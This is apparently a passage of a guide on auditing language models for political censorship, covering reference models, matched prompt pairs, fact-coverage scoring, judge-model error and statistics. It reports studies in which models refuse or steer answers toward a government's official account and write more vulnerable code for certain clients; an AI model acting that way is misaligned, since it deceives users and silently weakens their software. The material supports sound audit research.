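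On average, the models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the others. The board also counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, saying in one case that it couldn't make a flyer critiquing Xi "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump.

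The choice of reference can reverse the verdict on a model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the flyers and limericks about restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none. Compared with Claude, Llama looks open, but compared with Grok it looks reluctant. (The board's text and one of its tables disagree about several of the Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models, so figures for those are less reliable.)

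A reference model can also have a gap on a topic that matters to an audit of Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan's authorities, compared with an average of 7.5% for Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. If an auditor used it as the only reference for such requests, a Chinese model's reluctance to criticise Taiwan's authorities could look normal. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about Taiwan.

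The difference in the board's results appeared in requests for political material. The study did not test factual questions, such as what happened in 1989, so it does not show that American models withhold facts about authoritarian governments. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion instead, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. A reference model may therefore be suitable for factual questions but not for requests to write criticism, so the auditor should check it separately for each kind of task.

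A reference may also be weaker in one language than in another. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it replied that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it said that the answer depends on the definition of democracy. An auditor who uses ChatGPT as the standard for Chinese answers may therefore apply a more lenient standard than in English.

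A reference model from another country may not be independent of the audited model. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, reports that American companies increasingly build on open Chinese models, and that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit some of its silences. But DeepSeek's distilled models inherited almost none of R1's censorship in tests by Naseh and colleagues. Where possible, an auditor should find out which model a reference was built on and whose answers it was trained on, rather than rely on its developer's nationality.

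Gaps in a reference can also affect which questions researchers ask. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that other models answered, so their set excludes any topic that R1 and the reference models avoid for the same political reason, and it cannot be used to detect that kind of omission.

### Panels and human-written sources

Using several reference models reduces the influence of any one model's habits. Suppose each of five references independently leaves out a certain fact in 20% of its answers. The chance that at least three leave it out is about 6%, so a majority vote would usually preserve the fact.

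This advantage depends on the reference models failing for different reasons. If all five learned from the same incomplete text and always omit the fact together, the chance that they all omit it stays at 20%, and adding more models of the same kind won't reduce it. Real panels probably fall between these cases, since developers train on much of the same public web. A panel of American models may also share rules about political content or caution about protests in dangerous places.

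A useful panel therefore includes models from several developers and countries and excludes any derived from the audited one. The auditor should also report the result against each reference separately, because an average would hide the disagreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast over political flyers. By contrast, Pan and Xu's refusal gap appears against all five of their American models, which makes it much more convincing than their result for answer length.

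To find a fact that every model leaves out, the auditor needs a source outside the models, such as court records, news archives, academic histories or an encyclopedia. Pan and Xu used an outside standard when they required a correct answer to include particular facts, so GPT-4o's answers could fail their test as easily as BaiChuan's.

The result then depends on how demanding the list of facts is. An answer about Gao Yu could satisfy Pan and Xu's requirement without saying why the authorities arrested her. Their measure can detect answers that miss the whole point, but it does not detect many soft omissions. Noels and colleagues made even more limited use of Wikipedia. The judge model used it only to check whether an answer broadly described the right person, while the panel of models determined what the answer should have mentioned. An accusation on a person's Wikipedia page would not count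 if only 70% of the models included it.

Human-written sources also omit facts. Human Rights Watch records abuses, so its reports are useful for facts about arrests but not for much else that a balanced answer might include. A censored encyclopedia would omit the same facts as a censored model. An auditor can reduce these problems by using sources with different political interests and by publishing the list of required facts so that critics can challenge individual items.

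An outside source also can't show what a model of a given size and age could reasonably have learned. A court record may prove that an arrest took place, but a small model may never have learned about it, and a model trained before the arrest could not have. If comparable models report the arrest and the audited model does not, the gap is more likely to be a topic-specific omission. If no model reports it, the auditor cannot tell from the comparison whether the models share an omission or an ordinary limit.

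## Can changing one detail of a prompt show that the topic is the cause?

An auditor can rule out differences in size, age and training text by comparing two answers from the same model. In counterfactual prompting, the auditor writes a matched pair of prompts, which have the same wording, difficulty and tone except for one element that may be sensitive, and compares the answers. The same weights produce both answers, so a general weakness should affect both about equally. A large difference therefore suggests that the changed element is responsible.

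Changing one detail of a prompt usually changes other things too. A different event has a different history and a different amount of writing about it, and the auditor has to work out whether either difference could have produced the result.

### Tiananmen and Kent State

On May 4, 1970, the Ohio National Guard fired on students at Kent State University during a protest against the Vietnam War, killing four and wounding nine. Frank uses the shootings as the American counterpart of Tiananmen. A simple pair would be "What happened at Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" and "What happened at Kent State University in May 1970?" Both questions have the same form and are about soldiers who shot at protesters. If a model describes Kent State in detail but declines to discuss Tiananmen, a general reluctance to talk about protests or shootings can't be the reason.

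The two events still differ in ways that could affect the answer. Tiananmen is much more famous worldwide, but that should make the question easier, so fame does not explain a worse answer. The death toll might, because estimates for Beijing run from hundreds to several thousand, and a model trained to be careful about mass killing could be more guarded there. English has plenty of text on both events, but a thin answer in Chinese may be due to web censorship limiting the training text.

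To test whether the death toll explains the omission, the auditor can add a second parallel event, such as Gwangju in 1980, where South Korean troops killed well over a hundred people. If the model answers fully about Gwangju, the scale of the killing is unlikely to be why it omits Tiananmen.

A reference model helps account for differences between the events that are harder to name. Suppose the auditor lists ten important facts about each event. The audited model gives eight of the Kent State facts and two of the Tiananmen facts, a gap of six. A reference model gives eight and seven, a gap of one, perhaps because the Tiananmen list is slightly harder. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves five facts that the difficulty of the list does not explain. Economists call this calculation difference in differences.

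### Four levels of provocation

Frank wrote 32 pairs of prompts on eight topics, with neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative versions for each. Each pair matches a sensitive prompt with a "Western parallel" that has the same structure. For example, questions about Xinjiang are paired with questions about the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Some matches are looser, such as Tibet with Western Sahara, a little-known territory that Morocco mostly controls.

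To check the wording, Frank gave all 64 prompts to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, which answered every one neutrally. Frank then combined the refusals of 20 other models. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the sensitive prompt but not its parallel. This is a weak test, since one stray refusal by one model is enough to pass it. Frank left the other three pairs, two about COVID-19 and one about censorship, out of later comparisons. Dropping pairs because they show no difference makes the average difference look larger, but only slightly here. For example, 16 refusals are 50% of 32 prompts and 55% of 29.

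The four levels help to separate political censorship from general caution. "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" is a neutral request for facts. A prompt that begins by calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator also invites the model to attack a living person, which it may have learned to refuse whoever the target is. Refusal of the neutral question is therefore much better evidence of censorship.

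If a model starts refusing only when the wording becomes provocative, the auditor has to compare its response to an equally provocative prompt about a parallel subject, such as a Western leader. A model that refuses both prompts is probably just cautious about harsh wording. If it accepts the parallel prompt, the topic matters too, as in the Oversight Board's test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers criticising Trump but not Xi.

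Frank reports that Chinese models refused some topics however neutral the question was, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only accusatory and provocative prompts. The evidence for this contrast is weak because Phi-4-mini was never tested on neutral questions in Chinese, the only language in which it refused. It refused none of the 32 English prompts, and Frank's Chinese set contains only accusatory and provocative versions. A better test would use all four levels in every language.

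### Changing only the language

An auditor can also keep the question and change its language, which keeps the event, and so its fame and death toll, the same. Frank gave the models the 32 sensitive prompts in English and 16 in Chinese. For Chinese answers that were not refusals, a judge model also scored narrative steering from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Steering in Chinese | Refusals in Chinese (of 16) | Refusals in English (of 32) |
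|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.83 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.33 | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-Z1 | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 3.54 | 2 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.83 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-4 | 1.08 | 3 | 0 |

GLM-Z1 answered questions about Tiananmen in English but refused them in Chinese. When it did answer in Chinese, it often gave the official view. GLM-4, from the same company, refused just as often in Chinese, but its other answers stayed almost neutral.

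Qwen3-8B refused four of 32 prompts in English and four of 16 in Chinese, but the change of language may not explain the difference. If all four English refusals were of accusatory or provocative prompts, the model refused those equally often in both languages, and its overall rate doubled only because the Chinese set has no milder questions. This uncertainty does not affect the models that refused nothing in English, since they answered the accusatory and provocative prompts too.

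All these counts are very small. One refusal in Chinese changes a model's rate by about six points, and another of Frank's tables lists four refusals for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini instead of three. In Frank's screen of other models, several large gaps found with eight pairs vanished with 32 pairs.

Phi-4-mini's refusals rose as much as GLM-4's when the questions were in Chinese. Microsoft has no obvious reason to train a model to protect the Chinese government, so a rise in Chinese is not enough to show that a developer censored a model. Phi-4-mini may have learned to refuse from Chinese web text, or it may handle accusations less well in Chinese. A complete test would ask about both events in both languages, which would help distinguish these explanations, but Frank asked the parallel questions, including those about Kent State, only in English.

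Frank's most striking contrast changes both the topic and the language, because the Chinese parallels are missing. Qwen3.5 scored 5 for steering on the sensitive prompts in Chinese, while every model scored about 1 on the parallels. But Qwen3.5 also steered its English answers, so the topic probably accounts for much of the difference.

Testing a third language can help show whether missing knowledge explains an omission. In 2025, SpeechMap tested Qwen3 on requests critical of China, and anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) summarises the results. Censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish. Qwen3 presumably learned from far less Finnish text than English text, so if missing knowledge were the cause, its Finnish answers should have been worse than its English ones. The pattern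 fits a habit of censoring learned mainly in Chinese and English, which carries over only partly to other languages.

### Taking the politics out of a prompt

Another approach is to remove the sensitive element. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,600 political prompts, half based on censored tweets and half on a list of topics sensitive in China, which a language model had recast for other countries. One prompt is a request for a plan that would let American protesters regroup if police arrest their leaders.

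GPT-4o then extracted the topics of each prompt and put them into a fixed template, "Can you answer questions about ...?" The researchers expected the template to hide the political intent. The table shows how often each model completely refused.

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
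| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

Refusals fell in all seven models. Yadav and colleagues single out Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model as censoring because a large part of their refusals remained after the rewriting. For Llama, this conclusion depends on how the researchers calculated the refusal rate, since they excluded the 87% of rewritten prompts that it answered with irrelevant or nonsensical replies. Llama refused only about 3.5% of all the rewritten prompts, a smaller share than Qwen or GPT-4o did.

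The study's rules for interpreting its results are also too broad, because they make any model that refuses at all appear to censor. Yadav and colleagues treat a drop in refusals as a sign of political censorship, because removing the politics made the model willing to answer. They also count every remaining refusal as censorship, because the rewritten prompt is harmless.

The rewriting changes the task as well as the politics. A request to write a plan becomes a yes-or-no question about what the model can discuss. A model that refuses to give a recipe for poison would probably still agree to answer questions about chemistry. To isolate the effect of politics, the researchers would need to rewrite non-political harmful requests in the same way and check whether refusals fell more for the political requests.

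In a second experiment, they avoided the problem of wording by changing the activations of two models instead of the prompts. They used 150 political prompts and 150 prompts about non-political taboos to locate the information that distinguishes the two kinds, then erased it while each model ran. Refusals of the original prompts fell from 63% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% in OLMo 7B. This is better evidence that political content matters, but erasing information can also damage a model. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, stopped working completely after the same treatment. Erasing an unrelated concept would show how much of the fall in refusals comes from damage.

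The study comes closest to a matched pair when it recasts the Chinese topics for six countries. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, refused a prompt set in China but complied with one set in France. Across all the models, refusals were most common for prompts about China and Russia and least common for those about the United States and France. Most of these models come from American or French developers, so the pattern does not show an effect specific to Chinese training. A language model also wrote each country's version from scratch, so some versions may have asked for something more harmful than others.

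### Changing who the code is for

Matched pairs also work for tasks other than answering questions, provided the auditor can score the result. In programming, for example, a model may omit a security check more often for one client than for another. The first client's code can then look normal but be easier to attack.

The security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to the full DeepSeek-R1, run without the filters of DeepSeek's own service (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The wording of each task stayed fixed, and only the system prompt changed, for example by adding that the code was "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 system prompts. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the system prompt named no client and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial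 control system in Tibet.

The Tibet figure is CrowdStrike's main example out of 121 versions, and the most striking result in a large set is usually partly due to chance. But CrowdStrike also found significant increases for Uyghurs and for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A judge model graded the code, and in 91% of a sample it agreed with a human grader about whether the code was vulnerable. Its mistakes could create a gap only if they were more common for some clients, for example if mentioning Tibet in the code affected the grade.

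R1 also refused 45% of the requests involving Falun Gong. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning before declining, so lack of ability does not explain the refusals.

A Llama-based model distilled from R1 showed the same weaknesses in its code, often more strongly. This is surprising, because Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled models censored almost no political questions. The weaknesses in the code may therefore have a different cause from the refusals to answer.

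*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* reports a failed attempt to repeat the result. A researcher who posts as gersonkroiz tried two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference, but warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method. With 100 answers per condition, a rise from 19% to 27% would often go unnoticed, and in one of the experiments 85% of the code was vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The failure is a reason for caution about CrowdStrike's finding but does not refute it.

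In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models and one American one in more than 2,800 trials, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* says the firm has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

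Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder showed the largest increase in those trials, and the company Hirundo chose it for a more tightly controlled test. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had the model repeatedly build the same web service, which let users register, log in and store a secret. One phrase in the system prompt named the client, and the model built 190 apps for each client. Hirundo then attacked the running apps using BaxBench, a public benchmark, so the result did not depend on a judge model's opinion.

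At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for "a US defense contractor" and 59% of those for "a Chinese defense contractor". Luria describes this 11-point gap as a 19% higher risk, which is the relative difference. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* that nearly 47% of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read other users' secrets, compared with about 37% for neutral clients. The vulnerable apps checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user.

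The result depended heavily on how the apps were scored. Antipov reports that an automated code scanner flagged only two of 1,840 apps, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144. An auditor who relied on that scanner would have found no gap between clients.

The two contractor prompts differ only in the country, but comparing them cannot show whether naming an American client weakens the code or naming a Chinese one improves it. Neutral clients help by providing a baseline. When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, attacks succeeded against 74% of the apps for the American contractor and 59% of those for neutral clients. But one neutral prompt named a football fan club and the other named nobody, so this comparison changes the type of organisation as well as the country. Testing French, Indian and Brazilian defence contractors would show whether the American one is the exception.

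As anoni.net points out, Hirundo first tried 11 tasks in a small sample and chose the one with the clearest gap. Even if client names had no effect, one of the 11 would show the largest gap by chance. If Hirundo generated all 190 apps per client after choosing the task, the result is sound for that task, but it doesn't extend to coding in general. The model also writes insecure code for everyone. Uren (2026) notes in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the code for the Chinese contractor, which did better, failed more than 50% of the time.

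Hirundo has a commercial interest in the finding because it repairs open-weight models for organisations. It has published a version of Qwen3-Coder from which it says it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. In that version, attacks succeeded against 56% of the apps for the American contractor and 55% for the Chinese one. A significant gap remained between the American contractor and neutral clients, and Hirundo attributes it to the type of organisation. Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions, but anoni.net had found no outside replication by November 1, 2026.

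## How is an omission measured, and when is a difference real?

Refusals are the easiest omissions to count, but counting them misses soft omissions and narrative steering. An auditor therefore needs a measure of missing facts and a way to check whether a difference between two topics or models could be due to chance.

### Why refusal counts mislead

Frank's results for the 16 Chinese questions, arranged by release date, show how Qwen changed over three generations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged steering on a scale from 1 to 5.

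| Model | Released | Refused | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 each (0%) | 5.00 |

The steering scores suggest that Qwen was censored all along, and that the newest models give the official account where Qwen3 sometimes declined to answer. An auditor who counted only refusals would instead conclude that Qwen became more censored in 2025 and that the censorship had ended by 2026.

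With only 16 questions, these rates are rough. Gemini also labelled two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as refusal-like, so even the zero depends on whether those answers count as refusals. Frank did not check the scores of 5.00 against human ratings.

A larger study found a similar shift. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. The models described politically sensitive photographs or introduced people and events by name. Across four Qwen generations, with 2,412 answers from each, the share of answers that advanced the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, then 21.4%, then 33.0%. The share of refusals went from 9.0% to 5.4%, then 2.0%, then 4.6%. The models also differ in size and design, so we can't tell from these figures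 why the behaviour changed.

In the same study, a search for refusal phrases caught 73% of open refusals but only 4.6% of steered answers. One steered answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue, near Tiananmen Square, as a military parade. Short answers were no longer a warning sign either, because the median answer grew from 203 characters in the oldest Qwen model to 806 in the newest.

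Refusal counts can also miss deflection. If replies are sorted only into refusals and answers, a deflected or heavily qualified reply counts as an answer. When *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* repeated its test in Chinese, the models deflected or heavily qualified 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Many of these replies sent the user to official channels.

### Scoring an answer against a list of facts

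Fact coverage measures what an answer includes. The auditor lists the relevant facts before seeing any answers, then sorts each fact into one of three groups: the answer states it correctly, contradicts it or does not mention it. Two rates follow:

fact coverage = facts stated correctly ÷ facts on the list

contradiction rate = facts contradicted ÷ facts on the list

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) sorts facts this way for 90 questions on topics censored in China. It reports contradictions differently, as the share of answers that contradict at least one fact.

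Suppose an auditor asks what happened in Beijing in 1989, and the model writes: "In the spring of 1989, students in Beijing held protests calling for political reform. The government declared martial law in May. In June, troops restored order in the capital without harming anyone. China has since enjoyed decades of economic growth."

| Fact on the list | Score |
|---|---|
| Students led protests in Beijing in spring 1989 | Stated |
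| The protesters called for political reform | Stated |
| The government declared martial law in May | Stated |
| Soldiers shot at civilians in June | Contradicted |
| Hundreds of people or more died | Contradicted |
| Protests also took place in other cities | Not mentioned |
| The authorities arrested many participants | Not mentioned |
| The government censors discussion of the killings | Not mentioned |

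Fact coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the contradiction rate is 2/8, or 25%. The sentence about economic growth is true but does not affect either rate, because that fact is not on the list.

A measure that checks only the statements an answer makes would give a very different result. If each of the four sentences counts as one statement, three are true, so the answer is 75% accurate. Dropping the false sentence would raise accuracy to 100%, but the answer still would not mention the killings, and fact coverage would stay at 37.5%. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) develops coverage scores because most earlier measures had this weakness. Its score is the number of covered facts divided by the total number of covered and missing facts.

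A refusal scores zero on both rates, so the auditor should report refusals separately. Otherwise a model that starts refusing instead of lying would appear more honest, because its contradiction rate would fall.

Low coverage alone does not show a topic-specific omission, because even a good answer rarely includes every fact on a list of expected facts. Yang and colleagues marked an answer as incomplete if it missed any expected fact or contained an error. By this standard, about 83% of the Chinese models' answers were incomplete, but so were about 89% of the other models' answers. Many prompts only asked for a description of a photograph, which gave little reason to explain the history. An auditor therefore has to compare coverage with a reference model's, or with coverage on a matched control topic.

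The type of failure was more informative. Among incomplete answers, 57.0% of the steered ones invented or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9% of the rest. Part of this difference follows from the definition of steering, which included giving a sensitive subject a harmless label.

The formula also gives every fact the same weight. An answer that mentions protests in other cities but not the shootings scores as well as one that does the reverse. The auditor can avoid this by reporting the central facts separately, but needs written criteria for choosing them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models graded the importance of details in medical consultations. Without written criteria, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With criteria it was 0.66, although a different pair of models graded a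 different set of details.

### Judge models miss omissions and invent them

Scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so auditors usually give the work to a judge model, and how they phrase the task matters a great deal. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes of medical consultations, planted one error in each, and checked whether a judge model scored the flawed note below the original. Guessing would be right half the time. Eight judge designs were right in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

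A smaller experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had a similar result. Qwen2.5-7B reviewed answer keys and detected 71% of wrongly added entries but only 10% of missing ones.

Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the two methods that worked this way flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes that had an omission, and they raised false alarms on 3% and 6% of complete notes. One missing detail in a long note is probably harder to spot than a massacre missing from an answer about 1989. An auditor should still give the judge the fact list and ask about each item, rather than ask whether anything is missing.

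Judge models also label answers evasive when people do not. Frank compared human and judge-model labels for 96 answers, most of them from models whose activations Frank had altered. The human rater called 16% of the answers evasive, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 32% and Gemini 45%. The human agreed with only 14 of Gemini's 43 flags and considered most of the other 29 answers partly factual, vague or accurate. Gemini also produced Frank's steering scores, so those may be too high.

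Yang and colleagues found the opposite error when they compared two judge models with the majority view of three human experts on 200 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 44% of the answers that the experts considered steered, and GPT-5.5 flagged 46%. False alarms were rare. The two studies used different definitions and instructions, so an auditor can't assume that judge models err in a particular direction.

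The human standard is uncertain too. Any two of the three experts agreed on steering only 65% of the time, compared with 97% for refusal. The main comparison also depended on the judge. Chinese models steered their answers 3.2 times as often as the others when Claude was the judge, but only 1.6 times as often when the judge was GPT-5.5 or the human majority.

Answers scored by two judge models still need human checks, because the judges can agree by making the same mistakes. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), an American and a Chinese judge agreed on 97.9% of 1,505 answers. On a sample of 150 that included many of their disagreements, the study's main judge matched a human 82.7% of the time. The sample was deliberately difficult, so this figure understates the judge's overall accuracy.

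### Correcting for known errors

If people label a sample of the answers, the auditor can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of real omissions that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of the other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978:

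true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 flags 20% of 800 answers. The estimated true rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), which is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. As a check, if 100 of the 800 answers contain an omission, the judge correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 70 of the other 700, which makes 160 flags, or 20%.

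The raw figure is too high here because complete answers greatly outnumber omissions, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. With this judge's error rates, the raw figure is too high whenever the true omission rate is below 50% and too low whenever it is above 50%.

Frank's counts suggest a sensitivity of about 93% for Gemini and a specificity of only about 64%. Both figures are estimates, so they add uncertainty to the corrected rate. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the auditor needs about 200 human-labelled answers to reduce the margin of error to about five percentage points.

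Comparisons between models are riskier, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. For example, two models might each omit facts in 10% of their answers. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.8 for the second, perhaps because the second model's style seems evasive, it will flag 13.5% of the first model's answers and 27% of the second's. Applying the same correction to both rates would not remove the gap.

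*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed that a shared correction can make the better model look worse. This is a real possibility in political audits. Frank's judges agreed almost completely about Tiananmen but often disagreed about Uyghurs, so their error rates probably vary by topic. The auditor should therefore have people label answers from every model, language and group of topics in the comparison.

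### Testing matched pairs

Once the auditor has reliable scores, a statistical test can show whether the sensitive topic does worse than its control by more than chance would explain. Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 matched pairs, with these results:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model refuses only the sensitive prompt | 18 |
| The model refuses only the control | 4 |
| The model refuses both | 10 |
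| The model answers both | 68 |

The model refuses 28 of 100 sensitive prompts and 14 of their 100 paired controls, a gap of 14 points. The exact McNemar test uses only the 22 pairs with different outcomes, since the other 78 don't show which topic the model treats worse. In 18 of the 22, the model refuses only the sensitive prompt, and in the other 4 it refuses only the control. If the topic made no difference, each of the 22 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 in either direction, would then be about 0.004. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the same test to compare a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama on the same words.

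Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and this one is well below that. A p-value does not show how large the gap is, so the auditor should also report the gap's 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 5 to 23 points. The test also cannot correct for badly matched prompts.

The same method can compare two models on the same prompts. In Frank's counts, Qwen3-8B refused four prompts that Qwen3.5 did not refuse, and no prompt went the other way. Four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight, so the p-value is 0.125, and the counts are weak evidence by themselves. The shift from refusal to steering is credible mainly because the much larger study by Yang and colleagues found the same pattern.

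For fact coverage, which can take any value from 0% to 100%, the auditor subtracts the sensitive answer's coverage from the control's in each pair, then averages the differences to estimate the gap. The standard error, which measures how much chance affects the estimate, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. If the average difference over 100 pairs is 12 points and the standard deviation is 30, the standard error is 3 points and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach because the subtraction cancels out the difficulty that paired questions share.

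### How many prompts are enough?

Frank's screen of 46 models shows how misleading a small set of prompts can be. The screen measured how much more often each model censored sensitive prompts than matched Western ones, first with 8 pairs and then with an expanded set of 32. Eight of the models returned too many errors to use.

| Model | Gap with 8 pairs | Gap with 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 |
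| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

With 8 pairs, ERNIE appeared to censor Western topics more than Chinese ones. With 32, it appeared to censor Chinese topics more, and its gap tied with Qwen3-8B's for the largest in that direction. Only two other models had gaps above 20 points, one from the Chinese company Meituan at +21 and Amazon's Nova at +38. Nova was the only one of the four from outside China. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may be responsible, but the models were tested through an online service, so a filter could also explain the gap.

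Frank attributes the early results to noise, since each of the eight prompts changes a rate by 12.5 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them. If the prompts were independent, a model that censored one sensitive prompt in ten would censor seven or more out of eight less than once in a million attempts. The original eight prompts may have been unlike the rest, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Kimi-K2's early result would have been statistically significant under the McNemar test (p = 0.016), so a small p-value does not rule out an unrepresentative set of prompts.

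An auditor can estimate in advance how many pairs a test needs. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to refusals, becomes roughly:

pairs needed = 7.85 × (share of pairs with different outcomes − gap²) ÷ gap²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. If outcomes differ in 22% of pairs and the true gap is 14 points, the auditor needs about 80 pairs. If outcomes differ in 10% of pairs and the true gap is 5 points, the auditor needs about 306. Frank describes 29 models as neutral because their measured gaps were within 10 points of zero, but 32 pairs are too few to rule out a true gap of that size.

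### What zero refusals can show

A model that refuses none of 60 prompts may still refuse some prompts of the same kind. If its true refusal rate were 5%, it would answer all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The auditor can therefore exclude a rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. For Qwen3.5's zero refusals in 16 prompts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 17%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of the limit.

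The usual formula for a margin of error fails here because it gives zero when the count is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 0 out of 60, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 6%, slightly higher than the figure above because the interval allows for error on both sides.

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every refusal. If a phrase search caught only 73% of them, the limit for 60 prompts would rise from about 4.9% to 6.7%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a count of zero sets no limit if nobody knows how many refusals or omissions the judge misses.

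### Repeated answers are not new topics

The 5% limit also requires 60 different prompts. An auditor who asks the same question 60 times and gets no refusals has learned a lot about that question but almost nothing about other topics.

Suppose an auditor asks about ten topics 100 times each, and the model always refuses three of them and never refuses the others. The refusal rate is 30%, but the auditor has tested only ten topics. The 95% Wilson interval for three out of ten is about 11% to 60%, and repeating the same questions more times would not narrow it. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent results would wrongly give an interval of about 27% to 33%.

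Repeating a question is still useful, because it shows how consistently the model responds. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) by a third. Even unlimited repetition would cut it by only two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

The simplest solution is to average the answers for each topic and test the averages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the answers for each person or organisation in this way, although it has about two billion data points. An auditor can instead keep the individual answers and calculate a clustered standard error, which allows for similarity between answers about the same topic. On one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times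 the ordinary one.

Different wordings of a question about one topic are not fully independent either. Frank's 32 pairs cover only eight topics, so they contain less information than 32 unrelated pairs would. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors can be too small with so few topics, and they recommend Bayesian methods.

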